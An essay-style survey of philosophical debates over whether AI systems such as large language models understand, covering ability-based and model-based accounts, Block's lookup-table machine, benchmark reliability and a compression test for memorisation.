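# Whether AI systems can understand without the structure of human understanding

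## What understanding is and three ways to fall short of it

On the usual philosophical account, to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another and how a change in one would affect the others. People who understand a car engine or a tax form can usually explain it, act on the explanation, and recognize when they don't know enough. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions about engines and tax forms too, often correctly and with an explanation. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. They disagree partly about the systems and partly about what "understanding" means, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the disagreement is often more about the word than the systems.

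In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two invented systems that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and derives nothing. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds, it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION can be slightly wrong where the table, which records actual falls, is right. On one test, LOOK-UP returns the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

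Two hypothetical scientists look at these figures. Dr Benchmark (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score) thinks LOOK-UP understands falling bodies more deeply, because it gets more answers right. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because the formula captures something about why objects fall as they do, which the table contains only implicitly, if at all. Running the same test again would not settle their disagreement, because Dr Benchmark thinks correct answers are at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks a score is only evidence of understanding and can mislead, as a thermometer reading can mislead about an infection.

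The difference between what understanding is and what counts as evidence of it matters in practice. A law student who does well on the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, usually also has knowledge of the law, some experience of it and an ability to handle new cases, and examiners treat the score as evidence of all three. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, can score in the top 10%. But GPT-4 has no experience of legal practice, and it may lack the ability to handle new cases that students with similar scores usually have. Anyone who infers legal understanding from its score therefore needs a further argument, unless they agree with Dr Benchmark that the score is the understanding.

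### Understanding and knowledge

Philosophers mostly explain understanding by contrast with knowledge. A person can easily come to know a single fact without connecting it to others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone who looks out of the window knows that it is raining but may have little idea why or when it will stop. Understanding requires connections, even in small matters. To understand why a coffee cup spilled, someone has to link the spill to the knee that knocked the table. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces back to Aristotle the view that people move from knowing that something happened to understanding why by learning its cause. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives a case in which knowing the cause is not enough. Someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows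 the cause, but one would still expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the moon's pull makes the water rise.

Most writers call the missing thing "grasping" or "seeing", which are metaphors. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, ties them to an ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" The formula for falling bodies, for example, shows that if the time doubles, the distance quadruples. It also shows that under the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 metres per second squared, an object would fall 3.2 metres in two seconds instead of 19.6. Someone who had just the table could get the first answer only for the times it lists, and could not get the second at all.

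Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, and the disagreement matters for machines because each side sets different conditions for understanding. Linda Zagzebski holds that people who understand something must also understand that they understand it, whereas they can know something without knowing that they know it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, accepts that this may be true of understanding concepts but denies that it is true of understanding the natural world, where a vivid sense of having seen the point does not guarantee understanding. The psychological evidence favours Grimm. People commonly think they understand how pedalling drives a bicycle or how a helicopter gets off the ground, but the psychologist Frank Keil found that they are often badly wrong.

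Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding requires true beliefs but can be acquired by luck. In his best-known case, a reader picks up an accurate history of the Comanche people when every other book within reach is full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that she knows this history, because she could so easily have read one of the others. Kvanvig says she still understands it, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together. Grimm replies with cases in which the book itself is accurate only by chance. Its author might have made everything up and happened to be right, or lightning might have struck a swamp and produced an exact copy of a sound history. A reader of that copy might follow the story's logic perfectly, but Grimm doubts that she would understand anything about the actual Comanche. If he is right, whether she understands depends partly on where her beliefs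 came from, and examining her present state of mind would not reveal what is missing.

Catherine Elgin relaxes the truth requirement too. Science relies on idealisations that are strictly false, such as the frictionless plane, and Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that a definition requiring truth fits neither science nor how people ordinarily speak of understanding. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she instead requires a connected network of commitments that is based on fact, responds to evidence and supports non-trivial inferences. EQUATION gives her view some support, because Dr Decode has good reason to prefer it as an account of how falling works even though it describes no fall through air exactly. Elgin's opponents answer that the formula helps because of what it gets right about gravity, and that leaving out the air contributes nothing.

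Despite these disagreements, Zagzebski, Kvanvig, Elgin and Grimm all take understanding to involve grasping how things relate to or depend on one another. Understanding also comes in degrees, though Hubert and Malfatti point out that there could still be a threshold below which "she understands it" is false. On one measure of depth, which goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model is deeper if it contains more basic principles. Newton's laws of motion are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because Kepler's follow from Newton's. By that measure, EQUATION is deeper than the table but shallower than a system from which one could derive the formula and see why the time is squared.

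### What goes together in people

A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. That ability suggests that she has explanatory structure, an internal organisation that captures why the facts about engines hold, so that she derives her answers from dependence relations instead of memorising them one by one. She can also explain what is wrong, which Grimm treats as a hallmark of understanding. She then acts on her explanation, replacing the fuel pump because she has concluded that it is failing. Epistemologists call this "because" the basing relation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, illustrates its absence with a student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and reaches the right answer independently of it.

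The mechanic also has a sense of her limits, and sends the electric car to a specialist. She has had contact with engines, both by working on them herself and by learning from teachers who had. Finally, she is conscious, in that she hears the misfire and experiences the moment when the fault makes sense to her.

In people, these features usually occur together, so we treat any one of them as a sign of the rest. Chicken-sexers, who sort chicks into male and female, are an exception. They can know the answer without being able to cite their grounds, and some philosophers conclude that knowledge, unlike understanding, can be inarticulate. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, since conspiracy theories often produce it, and the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. With AI systems, however, we can't assume that these features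 usually occur together. Nguyen contrasts people's fairly smooth progress from beginner to expert with the "jagged intelligence" of systems that solve research-level mathematics problems and have also made mistakes in trivial arithmetic.

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It is usually a transformer, a design in which the network represents each piece of text based on the pieces around it. Developers first train the network to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the values slightly so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of writing.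 In a second stage, people rate the model's answers, or a program checks its solutions to problems, and further training makes the better answers more likely. Developers then normally freeze the values. In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its predictions. Some parts of the network may end up working like LOOK-UP and others like EQUATION, and it may be impossible to tell which from the output alone.

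### Three functional failures

Chacón Sartori sets out three ways a system can fall short of understanding. Each rests on a functional criterion, a test of what the system does or how its parts work together, regardless of what it is made of or what, if anything, it feels.

A system may produce correct outputs while its processing lacks the structure that goes with understanding why they are correct. For example, a pupil can learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, and get every exercise right without knowing why the rule works. Unlike a look-up table, she can apply the rule to fractions she has never seen.

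An explanation may also be coherent but get the causes wrong. Grimm gives the example of someone who opens the refrigerator, finds the light off and the inside warm, and sees that the cord is unplugged. He thinks he understands why the refrigerator stopped. In fact it had short-circuited, and someone unplugged it for fear of fire. His explanation is coherent and draws on a true generalisation about refrigerators and electricity, but it is wrong about this refrigerator. Plugging it back in would reveal the error, because the light would not come on as his explanation predicts. A causally grounded explanation names the causes actually at work, and the test is whether it correctly predicts what an intervention would change. Chacón Sartori calls this property "grounding". It has little to do with "symbol grounding", which concerns the connection between a system's words and the things they stand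 for.

People also get the causes of their own behaviour wrong. Chacón Sartori cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found in 1977 that healthy people, when asked why they preferred one item to another, gave plausible reasons that had not produced the choice. This is called confabulation, which means giving a plausible but false account of causes or reasons without intending to deceive. So an LLM's account of why refrigerators fail can be right while its self-explanation, its account of how it reached that answer, is wrong, or the reverse.

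The remaining failure is that the system cannot reliably distinguish the contexts where its patterns apply from those where they break down. This can happen even when its outputs and explanations are both correct. For example, a driver from a warm country might brake well on dry tarmac and be able to explain why the car stops, then brake the same way on her first icy road. Her failure is that she does not recognize ice as a different case, though a beginner could be excused for lacking the skill to drive on it. Chacón Sartori gives the contrasting example of a diagnostician who identifies a disease, knows that she cannot treat it, and refers the patient.

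Even EQUATION, Dr Decode's favourite, does badly on this last count. It takes only a time as its input, so it returns 19.6 metres for two seconds whether the object is a cannonball or a feather, and it cannot mark the feather as an exception. A version of LOOK-UP that returned a blank for every time missing from its table would at least flag some of its gaps. One system can do better than another on explanatory structure but worse on limits, so it is hard to defend a single ranking of systems by "how much they understand".

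Chacón Sartori describes his criteria as deliberately minimal and claims that judging a system by them attributes no mental states to it. On his view, words such as "grounded" apply literally to an LLM's explanations, but they apply because of a measurable match between what the explanation predicts and what happens. His claim about mental states is easier to accept for some of his terms than for others. Anyone can check whether an explanation predicted the right change, and a climate model can pass that test without raising any question about minds. But whether a system acted *because of* its explanation sounds more like a question about its reasons, and one might think that only something with beliefs can have reasons. Chen and colleagues describe it as controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs. A philosopher who thinks that having a mind just is having the right functional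 organisation may also say that Chacón Sartori has attributed mental states whether he meant to or not. Neither objection refutes him, but his disclaimer does not settle whether his criteria attribute mental states.

### Four places to look for understanding

Chen and colleagues sort the competing views by where each one locates understanding. They don't defend any of these views, and they allow that "understanding" may have several legitimate senses.

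Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Suppose the table lists only whole seconds and someone asks how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no entry. Generalisation, success on cases that a system did not meet in training, is also performance, so Dr Benchmark could change her mind about LOOK-UP without examining how either system works internally. It is harder for her to say how far an observed ability extends. A good record in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

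Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having and using suitable internal representations. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not, even on inputs where the two return identical answers. Researchers often call a representation like EQUATION's a world model or inner model. The account needs a criterion for which internal properties count and a reliable way to detect them. It also has to deal with representations that are present but not put to use. If a scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying the law, few people would say that the person understood it.

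The other two views are requirements that can be added to either account. The first concerns causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. The ability or representation must have come about through a suitable connection to the thing understood. This requirement can change which system counts as understanding. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falling objects, air resistance included, while the example leaves the history of EQUATION unspecified. The second requirement is subjective experience. It has some appeal when the thing to understand is another person's grief, but it doesn't readily distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP. Both requirements come up in arguments over the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions, without understanding any Chinese.

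Hybrid views are possible, and many people probably hold one without having worked it out. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who debate whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded internal layers that correspond to key features of anxiety, another has excellent test scores, a third has the system's training history, and a fourth has a theory about its experience. They could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether a clinic may use the system as a therapist, because each has a different view of what the facts would need to show.

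Even with an account of understanding, assessing a claim that "S understands T" requires specifying both S, the system, and T, what it is said to understand. "LLMs" can mean the whole class of models, one trained model with its values frozen, a trained model with live resources such as web search or a person's prompts, or the model and the person together as a single unit. The answer can depend on which is meant. For example, EQUATION cannot produce a distance for the Moon on its own because it has no input for gravity, but EQUATION together with a physicist who edits the value of g can. Human cases have the same ambiguity. A graduate may understand a piece of logic only with pencil and paper to hand, and the scientific community may understand something that no single scientist does.

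T is the target, the thing that the system does or does not understand. "Language" includes word meanings, English syntax and much else, and success with one part is weak evidence about another. The sense of "understand" can also change with the target. Understanding a programming language may require something quite different from understanding a person, and someone who thinks that understanding a person requires experience need not think the same about a programming language. Commercial products can also make it hard to identify the system. What looks like one model may route each question to one of several models or modes of operation without the user seeing it, and Chen and colleagues accept that researchers may then have to attribute understanding at whatever level they can observe.

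## The view that understanding is an ability

Teachers judge whether a pupil understands fractions by what she can do. They ask her to add some, explain a step and find the mistake in someone else's answer. If she does all this reliably, they say that she understands. On an ability-based account, understanding fractions is just being able to do these things. A machine that could do everything she can do with fractions would therefore understand them too, however it worked. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the machine lacks, and explain how people have judged one another's understanding well enough for thousands of years without considering it.

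### Turing, Wittgenstein and Ryle

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He wanted to allow machines whose engineers could not explain how they worked. He also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game because of it, but he thought this objection did not matter if a machine could win. In effect, he treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

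Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is the part of his paper that bears most directly on understanding. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing notes that examiners already use an oral exam to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines examining a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. To pass, the machine has to defend its choices, compare them with alternatives and deal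 with objections it could not have prepared for one by one. Turing contrasts this with a device that merely plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a similar thought about words. Wittgenstein says that in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. A builder's assistant who brings a slab when the builder calls "Slab!", and who can call for one himself, understands the word. He needs no mental picture, and having one would not amount to understanding if he then brought a beam. Wittgenstein also considers a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The formula might come into the pupil's mind without his being able to go on, so understanding the series can't consist in having the formula in mind. Wittgenstein compares the word "understands" with "can". He would probably not have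 welcomed the use of his work to defend machine understanding, since he tied language to a shared human way of life and thought that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. However, the likeness he had in mind was largely in behaviour.

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) argues against the main alternative, the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the agent performs an inner act of considering propositions, such as the rules for doing it well. Ryle objects that people can also consider propositions stupidly, for example by picking an irrelevant rule. If the considering has to be intelligent, the doctrine requires another act of considering behind it, and so on without end. So at some point the intelligence must lie in how someone does a thing. Ryle describes a chess player who has memorised all the advice an expert can give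 him and can recite it on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle calls this museum-possession of the advice, as the blog essay *Ryle's Error* (2012) explains. A player with workshop-possession can reason with the advice and draw the right inferences, which takes understanding and counts as knowing how. A skill also differs from a habit produced by drill, which shows itself in one way, because a skill shows itself in indefinitely many ways, including in how people notice and correct their own mistakes.

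Some philosophers reply that an inner state can guide an action without anyone consulting it intelligently. It may just be "triggered" at the right moment, which would stop the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* answers that the state then no longer explains what it was meant to explain, so it is unclear why anyone needs to posit it. That seems too quick, because EQUATION applies its formula for falling bodies without first considering whether to, and the formula still explains why it gets new cases right. Ryle's regress refutes the view that intelligence always comes from a prior act of intelligent thought, but it leaves open whether intelligence requires a certain kind of mechanism.

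### The abilities in understanding why

James Woodward's questions about what would have happened if things had been different give a more exact test. Hitchcock and Woodward read them as questions about idealised interventions. An intervention changes a cause in a way that affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a gardener wants to know how a plant's height depends on water. If she waters only the plants by the window, they may also get more light, so a difference in height could come from either. Picking plants at random brings her closer to the ideal. Someone who can say how tall a plant would grow under such an intervention has information about what its height depends on. According to Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, this is precisely what makes causal information explanatory on Woodward's view. She adds that explanations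 in biology, psychology or the social sciences can meet this condition just as well as detailed physical ones can. The condition does not require a particular vocabulary or a particular kind of brain.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a longer list of abilities in "Understanding Why" (2016). Suppose that a loaf failed to rise because the yeast was dead. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and can explain it in her own words. She can conclude that the loaf would not rise if she is told that the yeast was dead, and she can work back from the failed loaf to the yeast. She can also do both for similar cases, such as a cake made with stale baking powder. Hills requires the explanation to be true and allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees. Her list is demanding enough that Pritchard's learner, who knows only that the moon's gravity causes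 the tides, might fail most of it.

A Martian could pass all of these tests. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that if a Martian learned to speak a human language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning for that language as justifiably as we credit a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Ned Block, the best-known critic of the ability view, accepts much of this. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. If psychologists then found that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians are not intelligent.

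### Block's machine

Block first revises the ability view to avoid the standard objections. Human judges are unreliable because people are easy to fool. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum published a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a sentence contained "father", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply.

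He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. A paralysed person and a clever person who has decided to act stupid both lack the disposition but have the capacity. This change also helps the ability view answer Snowdon's objection to Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, that knowing how need not consist in a practical capacity. A chef who has lost both arms still knows how to make an omelette. Defenders of the ability view can reply that she keeps the capacity but has lost the means to exercise it. On the repaired view, a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

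Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. The number of exchanges that people could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. In some of these exchanges, one party always replies sensibly. A very large team could in principle write all of those out, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and store them in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

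The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone could type in an hour, so by the repaired definition it is intelligent. But it only searches a list, and Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The argument does not depend on the one-hour limit, because a longer list would cover a longer test. It also applies to robots. If a robot's senses can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of them.

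The machine would do equally well on the harder tests. If someone asks why the loaf didn't rise, it prints a good explanation in what appear to be its own words. If they ask what would have happened with fresh yeast, or ask about the cake, it prints the right answer because the programmers foresaw those questions too. It would also pass Turing's oral exam, even though it is an enormous set of recordings with a switch to select among them.

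One could object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which people normally apply on the basis of performance. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into his game against the other. Once we learn this, we stop taking his play as a sign of intelligence, so the ordinary concept already allows that performance can mislead. Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, though the story might suggest that the fault is that its cleverness belongs to someone else. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tapes without any programmers, because its processing would be the same.

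Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, and concludes that Block has not shown that inner processes matter. Block acknowledges at least one gap in the machine's behaviour: with old tapes, it could not discuss this week's news. Block replies that neither could an intelligent castaway who had heard nothing for twenty-five years, and that the programmers could choose to imitate him. However, the castaway could talk about the weather outside his hut, and the machine that converses by typing could not. Block's robot could, if its table also covered everything it might see.

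### Whether an impossible machine proves anything

If there are 10 sensible choices for each word in a conversation, there are 100 possible sequences of two words, 1,000 of three, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store an entire conversation, there would not be enough atoms to list all the conversations of any length over 80 words. Block gives a larger figure. He takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. He also describes a machine that needs less storage because it stores shared openings only once, in a branching tree, and holds only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator supplies half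 of the 1,000 words, this reduces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁵⁰⁰, which is still far too many to store.

A critic can therefore say that Block has refuted nothing, since no one could build a machine that works this way. Block answers that his target is a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every case one can coherently describe, so a counterexample only needs to be logically possible. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head. He also says that the laws that rule out the machine are laws of physics, and that human psychology would not have to change for it to exist.

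Block's answer works against Dr Benchmark if she holds that understanding consists only in giving correct answers. But it will persuade only people who share his verdict on the machine, and some may distrust any intuition about an object with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Block admits elsewhere in the paper that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate. Here he argues that his verdict rests on how simple the search is, and that the search stays equally simple however long the list gets.

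But the size of the table matters a great deal to someone who treats good conversation as evidence of understanding. Neither Turing's imagined computer, with its 10⁹ binary digits, nor an LLM with a trillion adjustable values could hold the table. If such a system replies sensibly to a very wide range of remarks, it can't be retrieving whole conversations from a complete list, but it may still not be doing anything very impressive. Block points out that people in long conversations misread sentences, get bored and say whatever comes to mind. A machine that only had to match them might manage with a modest store of conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's.

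### From scores to an ability

A second difficulty for the ability view is that an ability includes what a system would do in cases nobody has tried, but any test covers only a finite number of cases. Ryle noticed this problem with a marksman. One bull's-eye could be luck, so we look at his other shots, how he explains his misses, and what advice he gives to the person next to him.

Statistics alone can sometimes support conclusions about questions a system wasn't tested on. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers (900 × 900). If a system correctly adds all 1,000 pairs in a random sample, one can be 95% confident that it would get no more than about 0.3% of the 810,000 wrong. This holds however the system works, even if it looks up every sum in a table. But the result doesn't show whether the system can add four-digit numbers. It probably can if it adds column by column and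 carries, but not if it has only stored the three-digit sums. Drawing conclusions beyond the range sampled therefore requires an assumption about how the system produced its answers.

However long a record of correct answers is, it also fits some rule other than the intended one. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who is told to keep adding two. He writes the correct numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. His answers up to 1,000 fit "add two", but they also fit "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". With people we rarely worry about this because we know a good deal about how they learn and how little they can memorise. An oral exam exposes rote learning because a student who has only memorised answers soon runs out of them. An examiner who doesn't know what a machine has stored can't rule out memorisation from the same performance.

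Defenders of the ability view can fairly reply that this is a problem about evidence, and that the evidence for every theory of understanding is finite. But the problem is more awkward for them than for others, because they hold that a system's insides are irrelevant to whether it understands, yet they may need to know about its insides or its training to find out whether it has the ability.

Optimising for a test makes the inference weaker still. Suppose that half of the students who take an exam understand the subject, and that 90% of those who understand it pass, as do 10% of those who don't. A student who passes then has a 90% chance of understanding the subject. If everyone drills on past papers and the pass rates rise to 95% and 60%, that chance falls to about 61% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)). These figures are invented, but the effect is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles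 Goodhart. Chen and colleagues note that AI researchers typically measure understanding by performance on a benchmark. If developers also train or select their systems to do well on that benchmark, or if its questions appear in the training text, a high score becomes easier to get without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

### What would exclude the table

Chen and colleagues expect any account of understanding to help explain what, if anything, is deficient about a look-up table. A defender of the ability view could answer that nothing is deficient, and that a machine that really could converse about anything would understand. This answer is counterintuitive but consistent, and it makes little practical difference because nobody will ever build the complete table. Most people who like the ability view would prefer to exclude the table, which requires adding a condition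 to the view.

Defenders of the ability view might require the capacity to keep answering forever, since any given lookup table runs out. But people die, so they lack that capacity too. A defender could reply that people would have it if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored. Block readily accepts this reply, because stating the condition requires distinguishing a language mechanism from memory and motivation, which is already a theory of what goes on inside.

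The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. On this version, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett told Block he accepted, a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing resources that multiply with each step of the conversation. Block objects that this too is a condition on inner processing, though a minimal one. He also finds it ambiguous. Some variant of his machine may qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings may not qualify if the system has to avoid it altogether. He then describes a computer that predicts a person's every reply by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. Its workload might not explode, yet Block thinks it arguably has no intelligence. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete, and the conclusion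 is much less obvious here than it is for the table.

Other philosophers include the extra condition in their definition of understanding. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, holds that to understand why something is so, one must have a representation of a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. Hills's list may also contain such a condition, because she requires people to *draw* the conclusion that the loaf won't rise from the information about the yeast. Block's machine can do this if drawing a conclusion only means producing the right sentence after hearing the information. But if it means inferring the conclusion from the information, the machine can't do it, because it infers nothing, and the ability then already includes a condition on how the answer is produced.

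Any condition strong enough to exclude a lookup table seems to require some internal structure. The least demanding may be a limit on storage, which an observer could check without decoding how the system works. A system with 10¹² binary digits of storage that can handle 10⁵⁰⁰ different conversations can't have a separate entry for each, so it must use the same stored material in many of them. This holds for people, Martians and LLMs alike, but it doesn't settle whether the shared material is a grasp of what depends on what or a large collection of shortcuts. Block likewise excludes only one very simple kind of processing, and he doubts that all intelligent behaviour shares a single kind.

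## The view that understanding requires an inner model, not a human one

On a model-based account, a system that reuses stored material to answer many questions understands its target only if that material includes an inner model and the system's answers come from that model. The parts of an inner model depend on one another roughly as the parts of the target do. EQUATION's formula is a very small model of this kind.

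The best reason to require a model is that a model explains why people can rely on a system in untested cases. A doctor who knows how the kidneys clear a drug from the blood can work out that a patient with failing kidneys needs a smaller dose, even if she has never seen that patient's combination of illnesses. A doctor who had only memorised past prescriptions would have to hope that one of them fitted. A model also makes mistakes easier to predict. For example, anyone who has read EQUATION's formula can tell that it will be wrong about feathers.

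The inner model doesn't have to be in words or resemble anything a person has in mind. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of honeybees. After finding nectar, a forager returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight. The angle and duration of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. Other bees follow several dances, in effect average them, and fly to the place. No single bee can do trigonometry, but the colony has a working model of where the food is. People rely on such models too. A physicist can catch a ball without first solving Newton's equations, and she might find it hard to say how she knew where to put her hand.

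### Four conditions that do not mention minds

Freeborn calls his version "systematic understanding". He offers it as a proposal for how to use the word with machines as well as people, and he doesn't claim that it captures what everyone ordinarily means. A system S systematically understands a property p of a target T to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
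2. M systematically tracks p without memorising it.
3. Suitable "bridge principles" connect the terms of M to those of T.
4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

EQUATION meets these conditions for the distance a heavy object falls in a short time. Its formula is the model, its bridge principles are that the input stands for seconds and the output for metres, and it derives the distance by doing the calculation.

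Each condition replaces something we would normally describe in psychological terms. Where we might say that a person has a theory or a set of beliefs, Freeborn requires only a part of the system that does that job. By "adequate" he means good enough for the system's purposes because it represents some real features of the target. The system could be a person, a program or an organisation. An intelligence service, for example, might understand the causes of a war even though no single officer understood all of them.

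We also distinguish seeing the point of something from learning it by rote. Freeborn bases this distinction on how compactly the system represents the target and how stable its answers are, so it doesn't matter whether the system experiences seeing the point.

People interpret their models: they know, for example, that *t* stands for time. Freeborn's bridge principles require only a stable link, so that the model and its target change together and the system can exploit this. In an AI system, the link includes the software that turns a scene into numbers and the software that turns the resulting numbers into a prediction. Developers have to fix these steps in advance, and the system has to run them automatically. Otherwise a user could read EQUATION's "19.6" as metres on one occasion and feet on another, whichever fitted the facts, and the credit would belong to the user. So the understanding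 usually belongs to the whole working system, not the neural network alone. Freeborn assumes, without arguing for it, that a physical system's internal states can be about something because of their role in prediction and action. Someone who thinks that only minds can have states about anything will reject the condition.

Finally, we would say that a person reasons from her model. Freeborn requires a fixed procedure that takes the system from a situation to a claim about p, and a network's ordinary run from input to output qualifies. If a researcher can read p off the network's internal activity, that is evidence about what the network contains, but it doesn't show that the network itself can derive p.

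### The compression test

Someone who has found a pattern in a set of records can write them down more briefly. Freeborn uses this idea, which statisticians call the minimum description length principle, to say what memorising is. Let L(D) be the number of bits (binary digits) it takes to list the data D outright. Let L(H) be the number it takes to write down a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the number it takes to fill in whatever H leaves open. Then H compresses D only if

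L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

In an invented example, an experimenter records how far a steel ball falls in 1,000 times, from a thousandth of a second to one second. The distances go up to 4,900 millimetres. Thirteen bits can distinguish 8,192 values, so she can list each distance in 13 bits and all of them in 13,000. This count omits the times, because every description needs them. Writing down the formula, the value of g and instructions for using them takes 500 bits. Because of air resistance and measurement errors, the formula's answers are off by up to about 15 millimetres, and correcting each one takes five bits, enough to distinguish 32 values.

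| Description of 1,000 falls | Bits for the rule | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of distances | none | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Formula | 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Formula with a term for air resistance | 700 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Small neural network | 22,400 | 5,000 | 27,400 |

The formula passes easily. The term for air resistance is worth including because it adds 200 bits to the rule but shortens the corrections by 2,000. LOOK-UP can't pass because it has only the list. Its store also grows with every new drop, while the formula takes 500 bits however many drops there are. Freeborn treats memorisation as the end of a scale where there is no compression, and expects most real systems to fall in the middle.

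The network in the last row has 700 adjustable 32-bit values and predicts the falls as well as the formula does. It fails the test, even though it might do just as well on new drops. With 100,000 drops it would pass, at 522,400 bits against 1.3 million for the list. The formula would also fail with 62 drops or fewer, because the list would then be shorter. Many of the network's values could probably change without affecting its answers, so a much shorter description of it may exist. Freeborn allows for this with the term "effective description length". But no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so the inequality works better as a definition of memorising than as a test to run on an LLM.

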